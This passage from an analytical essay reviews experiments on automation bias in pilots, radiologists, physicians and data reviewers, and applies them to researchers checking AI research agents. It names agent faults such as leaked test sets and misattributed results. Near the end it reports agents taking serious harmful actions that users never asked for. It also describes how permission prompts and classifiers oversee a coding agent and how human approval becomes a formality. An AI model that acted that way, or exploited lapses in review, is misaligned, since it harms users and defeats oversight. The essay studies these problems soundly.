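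On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average choice was 0.01. Students generally followed the more reliable source and showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable. The averages in the other two scenarios, about an overheating car and a nuclear reactor, were also close to zero. Skitka concluded that people don't discount contrary evidence once they have it, so the errors in the simulator must have come from failing to look for it.

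The car and reactor scenarios also showed a preference for acting over doing nothing. In the reactor scenario, students leaned towards the computer when it recommended a shutdown (an average of 0.36) and towards the gauges when the gauges indicated one (−0.38). In the simulator, the aid's wrong instructions always called for action, while the gauges often indicated that none was needed. Some of the 3.92 commission errors may therefore reflect a preference for action that has little to do with automation.

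I would not put much weight on scenarios as evidence about whether people notice what a gauge shows, because they removed the need to look. Skitka gave students both messages and a percentage for each, then quizzed them to make sure they had taken it all in. The results show that people can weigh two sources sensibly when both are laid out for them, but not that someone who glances at a gauge in the middle of other work will register the reading.

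Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a simulation that recorded which readings each participant opened. Participants supervised the life-support system of a space capsule, and an automated aid diagnosed its faults. To check a diagnosis, they had to click on each relevant reading, which then stayed visible for ten seconds. In two earlier studies with this simulation, 21% and 75% of participants acted on a wrong diagnosis. Most of those who did had not opened enough readings to verify it. Only a minority of the participants who had opened all the readings they needed made the error.

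That supports Skitka's conclusion about the usual cause, but that cause does not account for every error. Manzey and colleagues suggest, based on their second experiment, that people can make a commission error in three ways: by checking incompletely, by seeing the contradiction and siding with the aid, or by opening the right reading without taking in what it shows.

### Professional pilots and a false fire warning

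Undergraduates with ten minutes of practice might defer to a computer because they have little else to rely on. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues published a study of professional pilots who flew aircraft with computerised displays. According to the trade publication Aviation Today, the pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Beforehand, the experimenters reminded them that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. During the flight, the alerting system gave a false fire warning.

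Nearly all of the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, reports that the pilots remembered seeing several indicators that confirmed the fire, and cited them to justify the shutdown. None of those indicators had been present. Mosier calls this "phantom memory" and reports it from a 2001 study as well. As the pilots remembered it, they had followed their own rule. They may have misread the displays at the time or filled in the missing signs later, and a questionnaire can't show which.

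A reviewer may honestly remember comparing a table with the log without ever having opened the log. This matters for any evidence that relies on reviewers' accounts of their own checking. O'Brien and colleagues' survey of researchers, for example, could overstate how often people read or ran the code.

Pilots might shut down an engine after any fire warning, whatever its source, so it is useful to compare levels of automation. Aviation Today mentions a separate study in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the aircraft's condition automatically. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 comparison by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on the aircraft. Pilots with automated aids made better decisions than unaided pilots when the aid's information was accurate and worse decisions when it was not, even though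 they could feel from the aircraft's movements that something was wrong. Inaccurate aids worsened decisions more when they recommended a response than when they only reported where the ice was.

Mosier thinks that experience can even work against a pilot, because experienced people see what they expect to see. But in a 2007 study by Mosier and colleagues, pilots who met contradictory information took longer to make a diagnosis and checked more displays. Under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses.

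### From the cockpit to an agent's results

Miss rates from the simulator are a poor guide to how often reviewers miss errors in a finished paper, because a gauge fault lasts only ten seconds, while a reviewer can read a paper at leisure. The simulations are much closer to the work of a researcher who supervises several running agents and answers their permission prompts while trying to write something else.

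Reviewers may need more than uninterrupted time to match the near-perfect detection of people who only had gauges to watch. Anyone who is paying attention can see that a pointer has left its normal range, but a reviewer can give 900 lines of code full attention and still miss that the code defines "duplicate" wrongly.

Checking also took almost no effort in Skitka's experiment, since accurate instruments were on the same screen as the aid. Students still followed about two thirds of the wrong instructions. Researchers rarely have such an easy check, and people are unlikely to check more readily when it takes an afternoon instead of a glance. On the other hand, the students were earning course credit and faced no consequences for being wrong, whereas researchers put their names on their papers. The pilots are the best available evidence that professional training doesn't remove the problem,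 but pilots, unlike scientists, train to react quickly to warnings.

Mosier's account of modern cockpits suggests a closer parallel to research review. Pilots often can't look out of the window to verify a reading, so they check whether the displays agree with one another, and the displays can agree even when a setting is wrong. The crew of an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992 apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but in the active mode the same digits commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. A results table containing a genuine number from the wrong run can mislead a reviewer in much the same way, because nothing about the table looks wrong.

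Except for Molloy and Parasuraman's single failure, the fault rates in these experiments are far higher than those of real cockpit systems. They may be realistic for research agents, since few of the agent-written submissions that Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined passed an integrity check.

Software of varying reliability kept people alert in the simulator, where a failure moved a pointer on the screen and anyone who looked could see that the software had got worse. An AI agent that does well on one task and badly on the next also varies in reliability, but faults such as a leaked test set or a wrongly grouped family of genes give no such visible sign. Unless reviewers check enough to find these faults, they won't notice that the agent's reliability varies, so the variation may not keep them alert.

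## Experiments in which doctors receive wrong advice

The students in Skitka's simulator had gauges that showed whether the computer's advice was right, but doctors usually don't. A doctor has to interpret a scan or a case history, which takes skill, and the computer's advice is an interpretation of the same material. A researcher reading an agent's analysis is in much the same position.

Researchers who give doctors wrong advice on some cases measure its effect on accuracy in different ways. Some compare accuracy on cases with wrong advice to accuracy on cases with right advice. Others have the same doctors read the same cases with and without the computer's advice, several weeks apart. A few randomly assign doctors to receive right or wrong advice. Comparing wrong advice with right advice can overstate the harm that wrong advice does, because right advice can raise doctors' accuracy above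 its normal level.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Much of this work follows the pattern of *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard classification of breast images that helps determine what happens to the patient next. Each mammogram came with a category apparently suggested by an AI system but actually chosen by the experimenters. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

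| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied share of suggestions adopted | Implied accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60% | 49% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37% | 72% |

The very experienced readers had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). There were only five of them, compared with 11 in each of the other groups.

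The last two columns come from a simple model, not the experiment. The model assumes that a reader adopts the suggestion in a share *q* of cases and otherwise judges independently, with accuracy *a*. The reader is then right in *q* + (1 − *q*)*a* of the cases with right suggestions and in (1 − *q*)*a* of the cases with wrong ones. The difference between these two shares is *q*, and *a* can then be calculated from either share. The model also assumes that the cases with wrong suggestions were no harder than the rest, and that readers deferred as often on easy cases as on hard ones, so its results are rough.

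If these figures are roughly right, the inexperienced radiologists did well to defer. On the last 40 mammograms, they would have been right about 49% of the time alone, but were right about 62% of the time with suggestions that were wrong in three cases out of ten. The very experienced readers gained nothing, with about 72% alone and 71% with the suggestions. A collapse in accuracy when the computer is wrong shows that a reader depends on it, but not that the reader would do better to depend on it less. An inexperienced reviewer of a good research agent may be in the same position as the inexperienced radiologists.

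### False alarms and missed cancers

Errors invented for an experiment may be easier or harder to spot than those of real software. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used mistakes that a commercial program had made. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans. They read every scan both with and without the program, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the program had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a vessel.

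Each level of experience had three readers, so each level produced 30 judgements of these false findings. Without the program, the inexperienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of their 30 judgements. With it, that number fell to 7, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI scan rose from 9 to 21. For the moderately experienced readers, the number of judgements with this certainty fell from 18 to 14, which could be chance. For the very experienced readers, it was 19 with and without the program.

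The same program raised the share of real aneurysms that the beginners found from 69% when they worked alone to 100%.

Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up on a finding by the AI, even if they doubted it. Many also assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the AI to miss very little, and they weren't very worried about what it might overlook.

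In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader caught 71% of these alone and 39% with the AI.

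The AI's false alarms had no such effect on the same readers. On 14 healthy mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, the median reader correctly raised no concern in 21% of cases when reading alone and in 39% with the AI. So the readers became less inclined to call a woman back for tests even where the AI recommended it. Some of the fall in detected cancers may therefore come from a general reluctance to recall women in the second round, when every reader used the AI.

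The eye tracking doesn't settle why readers detected fewer cancers with the AI. On the missed cancers, readers fixed their gaze on a point 0.44 times per second with the AI and 0.47 times without it. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, says this data explains the lost detections because it shows that visual search contracted. But a drop of about 6% in this rate seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half of the detections. An average rate also can't show whether readers looked at the tumour. They may have looked at it and taken the AI's failure to flag it as evidence that it was harmless.

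### Giving up a correct reading

Skitka concluded from written scenarios that people don't discount contrary evidence once they have it, but the mammography experiments cast doubt on that as a general rule.

In Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues' *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, six radiologists each read 200 mammograms. The experimenters secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations up or down by one category. In half of the altered cases, the radiologists saw the recommendation before making a judgement, and they followed it 36.1% of the time. In the other half, they recorded their own judgement first, then changed a correct reading to agree with the wrong recommendation in 33.9% of those cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. They had already examined the image before making these changes, so a failure to look at it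 cannot explain the errors.

It is sometimes sensible for doctors to change their minds after seeing an AI's output. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had three breast radiologists read 758 mammograms, first alone and six weeks later with an AI system. Half of the women had cancer. After seeing the AI's output, the radiologists withdrew 66 suspicions in one of the two reading positions and 102 in the other. About two thirds of these women were healthy. The radiologists withdrew suspicions more readily when they were based on a subtle distortion of the tissue than on calcium deposits, which are easier to point to.

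After discussing the flagged cases in pairs, the radiologists using the AI missed 39 cancers they had caught without it and caught 16 they had missed without it. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the radiologists had become quick to recall women because the set contained so many cancers, and that the AI, which was calibrated for ordinary screening, shifted them back towards the balance between missed cancers and false alarms it was set for. If so, reviewers can adopt an AI's threshold for suspicion as well as its individual answers. A research reviewer might likewise become less suspicious when an agent rates most of the anomalies in its own work as minor.

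### Physicians who could consult ChatGPT

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of written reasoning, which is closer to research than the mostly perceptual task of reading a mammogram. The 44 physicians, in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use ordinary medical references and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

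Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 22 physicians to a control group, which received unmodified recommendations, and 22 to a group whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the medical news service NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The control group scored 84.9% on average and the other group 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

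These scores are totals of points for several parts of a physician's answer, so they are not the share of cases diagnosed correctly. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), a physician lists three possible diagnoses for each case with the findings for and against each, chooses the most likely one, and proposes up to three next steps. Graders award points for every part, and more for a fully correct answer than for a partly correct one. Copying a bad list of diagnoses can therefore lose a physician points several times over, but a physician who reaches the wrong conclusion can still earn points for good reasoning. An easier measure to interpret is the share of cases in which the physician's top choice was right, which was 90.5% in the control group and 76.1% in the other group.

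Both averages for the group with planted errors include the three cases in which the advice was sound. If these physicians did as well on the sound cases as the control group, they must have chosen the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the faulty ones. That would be almost 29 percentage points lower than the control group, even though some of these physicians never looked at the advice.

Forty-four physicians were enough to show that the planted errors lowered scores. The registered plan was to recruit 50, which was expected to be enough to detect a difference of 8 points, and the observed difference was larger. But the result comes from only three cases with planted errors, and recruiting more physicians would not show whether other errors mislead people as much. Groups of 22 are also too small to compare junior with senior physicians, or one specialty with another.

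The trial had no group without ChatGPT. Part of the gap could therefore come from help that the control group received and the other group didn't. A physician who spotted every planted error and ignored it would still have had to solve those three cases without any useful advice, while the control group had a sound answer to consult. Nor was there a group without AI training, so the trial shows that trained physicians are still vulnerable but leaves open whether training made them less so. (A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a possible remedy with 72 AI-trained physicians.)

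### Good advice, taken and refused

Experiments with planted errors use far more wrong advice than a hospital would tolerate. In two large trials with ordinary error rates, doctors did better with AI. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard two readers, and cut the reading workload by 44%. In a trial with 685 patients, software that marked suspicious tissue during a colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%.

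AI has helped doctors less in written diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and left others with conventional references. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sánchez notes that GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians using it may have rejected correct answers or asked it worse questions than the experimenters did.

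This result also helps interpret Qazi's trial, which had no group working without AI advice. If physicians gain almost nothing from correct advice, most of the 14-point difference must be harm from the wrong advice. But Qazi's control group, which received correct advice, may well have gained more than Goh's physicians did, because Qazi's physicians had 20 hours of training and received finished recommendations, while Goh's had to put their own questions to the model.

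Radiologists in another Swedish screening trial gave less weight to an AI than to a colleague. The AI worked as an independent third reader alongside two radiologists. According to the trade publication DOTmed, the clinic recalled 14.2% of women flagged only by one radiologist but 4.6% of those flagged only by the AI, although the AI's flags identified cancer at a higher rate. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports a concern that radiologists in this trial agreed too often with the AI's wrong flags and too rarely with its right ones. So the same group can show automation bias and under-reliance at once. A research group that wants to know whether its members trust an agent too much would have to count the good work they reject as well as the bad work they approve.

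### Whether experience protects

Most of these experiments suggest that experienced doctors resist wrong advice better. In Dratsch's experiment, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as beginners when the suggestion was wrong, but moderately experienced ones were hardly better than beginners. In Pesapane's, the least experienced readers followed wrong advice in 41.7% of the cases where they saw it first, and the most experienced in 30.0%. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested radiology residents with cancer-risk estimates from a language model, some deliberately wrong. The residents chose the right next step in 84.0% of assessments with good estimates and 67.3% with bad ones. With bad estimates, diagnostic accuracy fell among early-stage residents but stayed stable among advanced residents.

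The groups at each experience level are tiny, some with only two or three readers, and the results aren't consistent across studies. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study with mammograms, found no significant difference in errors by experience.

Experience probably protects better against false alarms than against omissions. An expert can check a vessel that the software has marked and recognise a harmless loop, but to catch something the software missed, the expert has to search the whole image as thoroughly as if the software weren't there. Taib's readers fit this pattern, since the AI's false alarms did not mislead them but its omissions apparently did. In research, an expert reviewer may likewise be good at rejecting an agent's implausible claim but much worse at noticing a leaked test set that the agent never mentioned.

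Resisting bad advice is also less impressive if the expert resists all advice. Medical Economics reports that distrust of algorithms is strongest among highly trained experts. Resisting bad advice doesn't seem to have made Kim's very experienced radiologists worse at finding real aneurysms, because they found about as many with the program as without it. They also read 23% faster with it, so a shorter review is not necessarily worse.

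In these studies, experience meant long practice at the task under review. A statistician who checks an agent's regression has that kind of experience, but the same statistician approving code for an unfamiliar simulation method is closer to a first-year resident. The 20 hours of AI training in Qazi's trial did not provide this kind of experience, since they taught physicians about the tool and not about the cases.

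### Earlier correct answers

Dratsch and colleagues showed every radiologist ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, and Kim and colleagues showed every reader five correct examples to build trust. Neither experiment had a comparison group that started without these correct outputs, so neither can show that a run of them makes readers less vigilant. Dratsch's radiologists read faster as the session went on, but people also speed up with practice.

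The best evidence that people miss more software failures when the software's reliability is constant than when it varies still comes from a flight simulator. Researchers could easily test this in medicine by giving half of the doctors a wrong suggestion among the first few.

There is some evidence that poor advice makes people warier. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 94 radiographers and students judged X-rays with an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. Their stated trust fell during the study, although each saw only three examinations and nobody told them the answers. Wrong advice still lowered their accuracy.

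### Labels, heatmaps and arguments

AI research agents justify their results in fluent prose, which might persuade a reviewer more than a bare label. NEJM Clinician calls this a "fluency trap" in its summary of Qazi's trial. The trial can't show that fluency was responsible, because both groups had access to ChatGPT's recommendations and differed only in whether some contained errors. Testing the idea would require giving some physicians a wrong diagnosis on its own and others the same diagnosis with an argument for it.

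Experiments with images come closer, but they use heatmaps, coloured overlays that show which parts of an image influenced the AI. In Pesapane's experiment, adding heatmaps cut the rate at which readers followed wrong advice from 36.1% to 17.8%. However, the round with heatmaps always came last, after the readers had already seen each mammogram twice. The experimenters had also altered the AI's recommendation but not its analysis of the image, so the heatmap may have contradicted the recommendation and revealed the error. When a real system misreads an image, its heatmap is likely to match the mistake. Dratsch's simulated system also displayed heatmaps, and the radiologists still followed many of its wrong suggestions.

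A heatmap at least shows the reader which part of the image to inspect. An agent's written justification helps in the same way if it names the file and line where a number comes from. If it only explains why the result makes sense, it adds to the reviewer's reading without providing anything else to check.

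## Experiments on checking AI-extracted data, paper screening and agent commands

When an agent names the source of a number, the reviewer can check the number against it, but still has to notice any mismatch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested how well people notice mismatches when the source is on the same screen. Other experiments have covered screening papers for a literature review, editing an AI-written abstract and approving an agent's commands, which are all ordinary research tasks.

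### Checking numbers against a table

For *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 people in the United States through an online platform for paid studies. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the participant had to mark the value as correct or incorrect. (A scope is a category of emissions, such as those from purchased electricity.) The experimenters wrote these values themselves, imitating mistakes language models had made on similar tables.

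They varied three things independently. The first three values were either all correct or all wrong. Some participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked one as incorrect, while others only had to flag it. Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus on top of the basic £1.95 if their accuracy was in the top 10%.

Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and four of their values were wrong. Someone who accepted every value would have been right 43% of the time, and someone who rejected every value 57%. The participants judged about two thirds of the values correctly.

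They caught 82% of the values with a wrong digit or similar slip, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or scope. The second kind resembles the misattributed numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in agent-written papers, which were real values from the wrong run. Here, people missed almost a quarter of these errors even though the right cell was in the same small table. In an agent's project, they may have to search hundreds of files.

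When a value was wrong under the definitions printed at the bottom of the screen, participants caught it only 31% of the time. One correct value looked wrong to anyone who didn't know there are two ways to count emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Much of the difficulty therefore came from a lack of expertise. The experiment had no group that read the tables without suggestions, so it can't show how many of these mistakes people would have made on their own.

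### The effort of saying no

Participants who had to type in a correction flagged fewer values and accepted more wrong ones. The abstract of *Bias in the Loop* rightly presents this as a drawback of the extra effort, but the same participants also rejected fewer correct values. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but a regression controlling for other factors showed no difference. The extra work seems to have made people more willing to accept any value, right or wrong.

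Research review usually has the same imbalance, because approving an agent's analysis takes a click, while rejecting it means explaining what is wrong and perhaps redoing the work. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the values and another correct those the first group flags.

The bonus made no meaningful difference, and neither did whether the first three values were correct. Unlike the experiments with doctors, this one had a comparison group that saw wrong advice at the start. But three tables may be too few to build or destroy trust. Nobody told the participants which values were wrong, so those who started with three wrong values could learn that the AI was unreliable only by catching the errors.

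Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. About 1,230 of them had answered six questions on AI and automation a week before the task, so the task could not have influenced their answers. Those with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values.

Sceptics may not make better reviewers everywhere. More than half of the scored values were wrong, so suspicious reviewers had an advantage. With an AI that was right 97% of the time, the same readiness to reject could easily lower a reviewer's accuracy, even if the reviewer caught more faults. Beck and colleagues also worry that AI researchers, who probably like AI more than most people do, would miss more errors when they evaluate such systems. That is a reasonable guess, though it is based on a sample of crowdworkers.

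Review time may be a poor measure of care. Participants spent about as long on tables with a wrong value (54 seconds on average) as on tables with a right one (55 seconds), and total time had almost no correlation with accuracy. In a regression that controlled for other factors, slower participants accepted fewer wrong values but also rejected more correct ones.

### Extraction in working reviews

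People who check AI-extracted data as part of their own project can do well. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Data Extraction With a Large Language Model* compared extraction by a language model, verified by a person, with extraction done entirely by people in six ongoing systematic reviews. (A systematic review collects and combines all the studies on a question by a documented method.) Adjudicators then judged the extracted items without knowing which method had produced them.

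Across 9,341 items from 63 studies, the AI-assisted method was 91.0% accurate and the human-only method 89.0%. About 99% of the data each method extracted was correct. Most errors were omissions, and the AI-assisted method made fewer of them, finding 89.4% of the data it should have found, compared with 86.5% for the human-only method.

The comparison is between finished products, so a good AI extraction could have made up for a careless check. But in a health economics case study, *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, AI-assisted extraction was 73% accurate on average, with 13% of items wrong and most of the rest incomplete or missing. For costs, a quarter of the items were wrong. If the model in the six reviews made mistakes at a similar rate, the people checking it must have caught many of them, but it may have been more accurate to begin with.

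People extracting data by hand were wrong or incomplete on about 11% of items, so a reviewer who lets some of an AI's errors through isn't necessarily doing worse than they did.

### Screening papers

Before extracting data, the people writing a systematic review decide which papers to include, often by reading thousands of titles and abstracts. They will probably catch a wrong inclusion when they read the full paper, but nobody looks again at a paper that was wrongly excluded. An AI that recommends exclusions can therefore change the review's evidence without leaving an obvious trace.

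*Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports preregistered experiments at Utrecht University that tested whether an AI's opinion changes these decisions. The 977 participants were Western graduate students, Asian holders of bachelor's degrees, and Western professionals. The experimenters randomly assigned each person to see abstracts that an AI recommended, abstracts it disapproved of, or abstracts with no AI opinion. Every participant saw some abstracts labelled with a prestigious journal, some with a less prestigious one, and some with none.

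The AI's opinion shifted decisions strongly and consistently in all three samples. Journal prestige had little effect, although academics have long worried that reviewers defer to it. It mainly led people to include irrelevant abstracts that carried a prestigious journal's name. Unlike the emissions experiment, this one had a group without AI input, so the shift was caused by the AI's opinion rather than by the difficulty of the task.

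These experiments undermine the idea that a person's final decision makes a screening process independent of the AI, though following the AI's advice can be sensible, as it probably was for the inexperienced radiologists. Under *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for AI-assisted reviews, reviewers should compare the AI's screening with human judgements before relying on it. The AI may then recommend exclusions in some reviews, but people decide whether to accept them. The comparison seems a stronger safeguard than the human decision, because people who decide after seeing the AI's recommendation to exclude a paper have already been influenced by it.

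Requiring approval doesn't guarantee that researchers check the output either. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, built a literature-review system that stops at several points until the researcher approves its output. After a short trial, 22 of 63 users said they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking. These are self-reports, and the users' actual behaviour could have been better or worse.

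### Editing a machine's draft

In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) gave 297 people with a computer science background the findings of published papers, each with an abstract to edit for an imaginary conference. The abstract was either the original or one written by the language model GPT-4o, and only half of the participants learned which. Participants received $15 and could earn another $15 if reviewers accepted one of their abstracts, chosen at random.

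| Abstract | Author knew the source? | Average edit, in characters | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | No | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human-written | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI-written | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI-written | Yes | 211 | 77.3% |

Authors who didn't know the source changed about 63 fewer characters in AI-written abstracts than in human-written ones. They found the AI's text more readable, and people edited readable text less. Authors with doctorates instead edited the AI's abstracts more heavily, which fits the finding that experienced radiologists resist wrong advice better. Trust in AI made little difference to how much people edited, unlike in the emissions experiment.

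Authors who knew that the text was AI-generated edited it no more than those who didn't know. If anything, they edited it less, although that difference could be due to chance.

The 159 reviewers were not told the source of any abstract. They compared each edited version with the original and accepted AI-based abstracts about as often as human-based ones. The acceptance rate was somewhat higher when authors knew they were editing AI text, but this difference could also be due to chance. Hazra and colleagues link the higher rate to the authors' editing effort, but the authors who knew made fewer changes, so more editing can't explain it.

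Light editing is also a poor measure of misplaced trust, because the experimenters planted no errors and a readable abstract may need fewer changes. The experiment shows that most people revise fluent text less, but not that they let false claims through.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), education experts reviewed identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, which was labelled as coming from either a person or an AI, and could revise that score. When the score was too harsh, their revised scores were 22% further from the objective rating if the original was labelled as AI-produced. Only the label differed, so the gap is specific to automation and not just the ordinary difficulty of catching someone else's mistake.

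### One dangerous command

A research agent may ask for permission dozens of times in an afternoon. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, reports a test of what happens to those requests. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a program that decides whether to allow each action.

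Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in an artificial environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only 6 that the classifier had allowed. If both had reviewed every command, they would have caught 943, so adding the human check to the classifier would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

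Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, and it is the most direct evidence so far of how quickly approval can become a formality. But about five in six testers already approved the command early in the session, so habituation can explain only a small part of the failures. In the flight simulator, too, most of the loss came soon after the software took over.

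The decline is also less certain than the overall figure. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, not between one person's early and late decisions. Someone who clicks through prompts quickly will reach the fiftieth sooner, and may have been careless from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it chose when to make the swap at random, or how many testers met the command late.

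### Harmless prompts, low stakes and a product to sell

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier post by the company, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93% and attributed it to "approval fatigue". Most prompts are for routine commands, so neither figure alone shows that people have stopped reading them. Approvals of the planted command are much better evidence, because a careful reviewer should have rejected it.

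Not reading the prompts could still be sensible if dangerous commands are rare. Suppose that one prompt in a thousand is dangerous and that ten seconds of reading always reveals it. Under the cost rule, reading is then worthwhile if a dangerous command would waste more than about 2.8 hours of work. Deleting a production database would waste far more than that, while deleting a scratch file would not. Among users, 62% have at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which openly skips review instead of giving the appearance of it.

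A more important objection is that the testers had almost nothing to lose. The code wasn't theirs, and a destructive command does no real harm in a test environment. Under the cost rule, they had little reason to check beyond wanting to do the job well. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of experiments on AI explanations, gives this objection some support. Many of the studies that found automation bias used online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker or absent when domain experts did a task from their own work.

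So the 13.6% is probably too low for developers working on their own projects, but the true figure would have to be much higher for the prompts to be a good safeguard. The mammography experiments with practising radiologists also suggest that real stakes don't remove the problem.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded them for harm, and 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. These users did have something to lose, but they chose their own mode, and people who approve actions by hand may work on riskier systems, so the approvals may not explain the difference.

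Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, published the test to justify a new default, and reports that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. Its choice of commands could easily have favoured a classifier designed to block destructive actions. That choice is less likely to explain why testers approved 910 commands that were meant to look dangerous to anyone who read them. The finding about people is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the classifier's lead.

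Anthropic's recommendations are more cautious than the main comparison suggests. The earlier post concedes that the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, and the August page still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The testers' average is weak evidence of how well a careful reviewer can do.

### Experienced users

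Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, compares people with different amounts of experience of Claude Code. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had around ten sessions behind them. (A turn is a stretch of work that the agent does before it stops or the user steps in.)

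Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. This is plausibly trust rather than neglect, since people who had stopped paying attention would have no reason to interrupt more. But someone who approves each action can also stop the agent by refusing, so part of the rise in interruptions may be objections that users would otherwise have made by refusing approval.

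Not all interruptions catch mistakes. Anthropic used its own model to classify them and found that 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the user had enough help to continue alone. Nobody planted faults in these sessions, so it is unknown what share of faults experienced users catch.

Human involvement was also less common on more complex tasks. For agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

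### Why people reject plans

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Many of the same people respond to both, so a general unwillingness to challenge an AI can't explain why they approve nearly every command.

A plan comes up once or a few times in a task and describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. The user can compare it with what they wanted without working out what a line of shell code would delete. Changing a plan also takes little work, because the agent hasn't started yet. In terms of the cost rule, a plan is more likely than a command to be wrong, takes less expertise to judge, and can waste hours if it goes ahead unchanged. A permission prompt, by contrast, interrupts a task the user has already agreed to, and approving it is the quickest way to resume.

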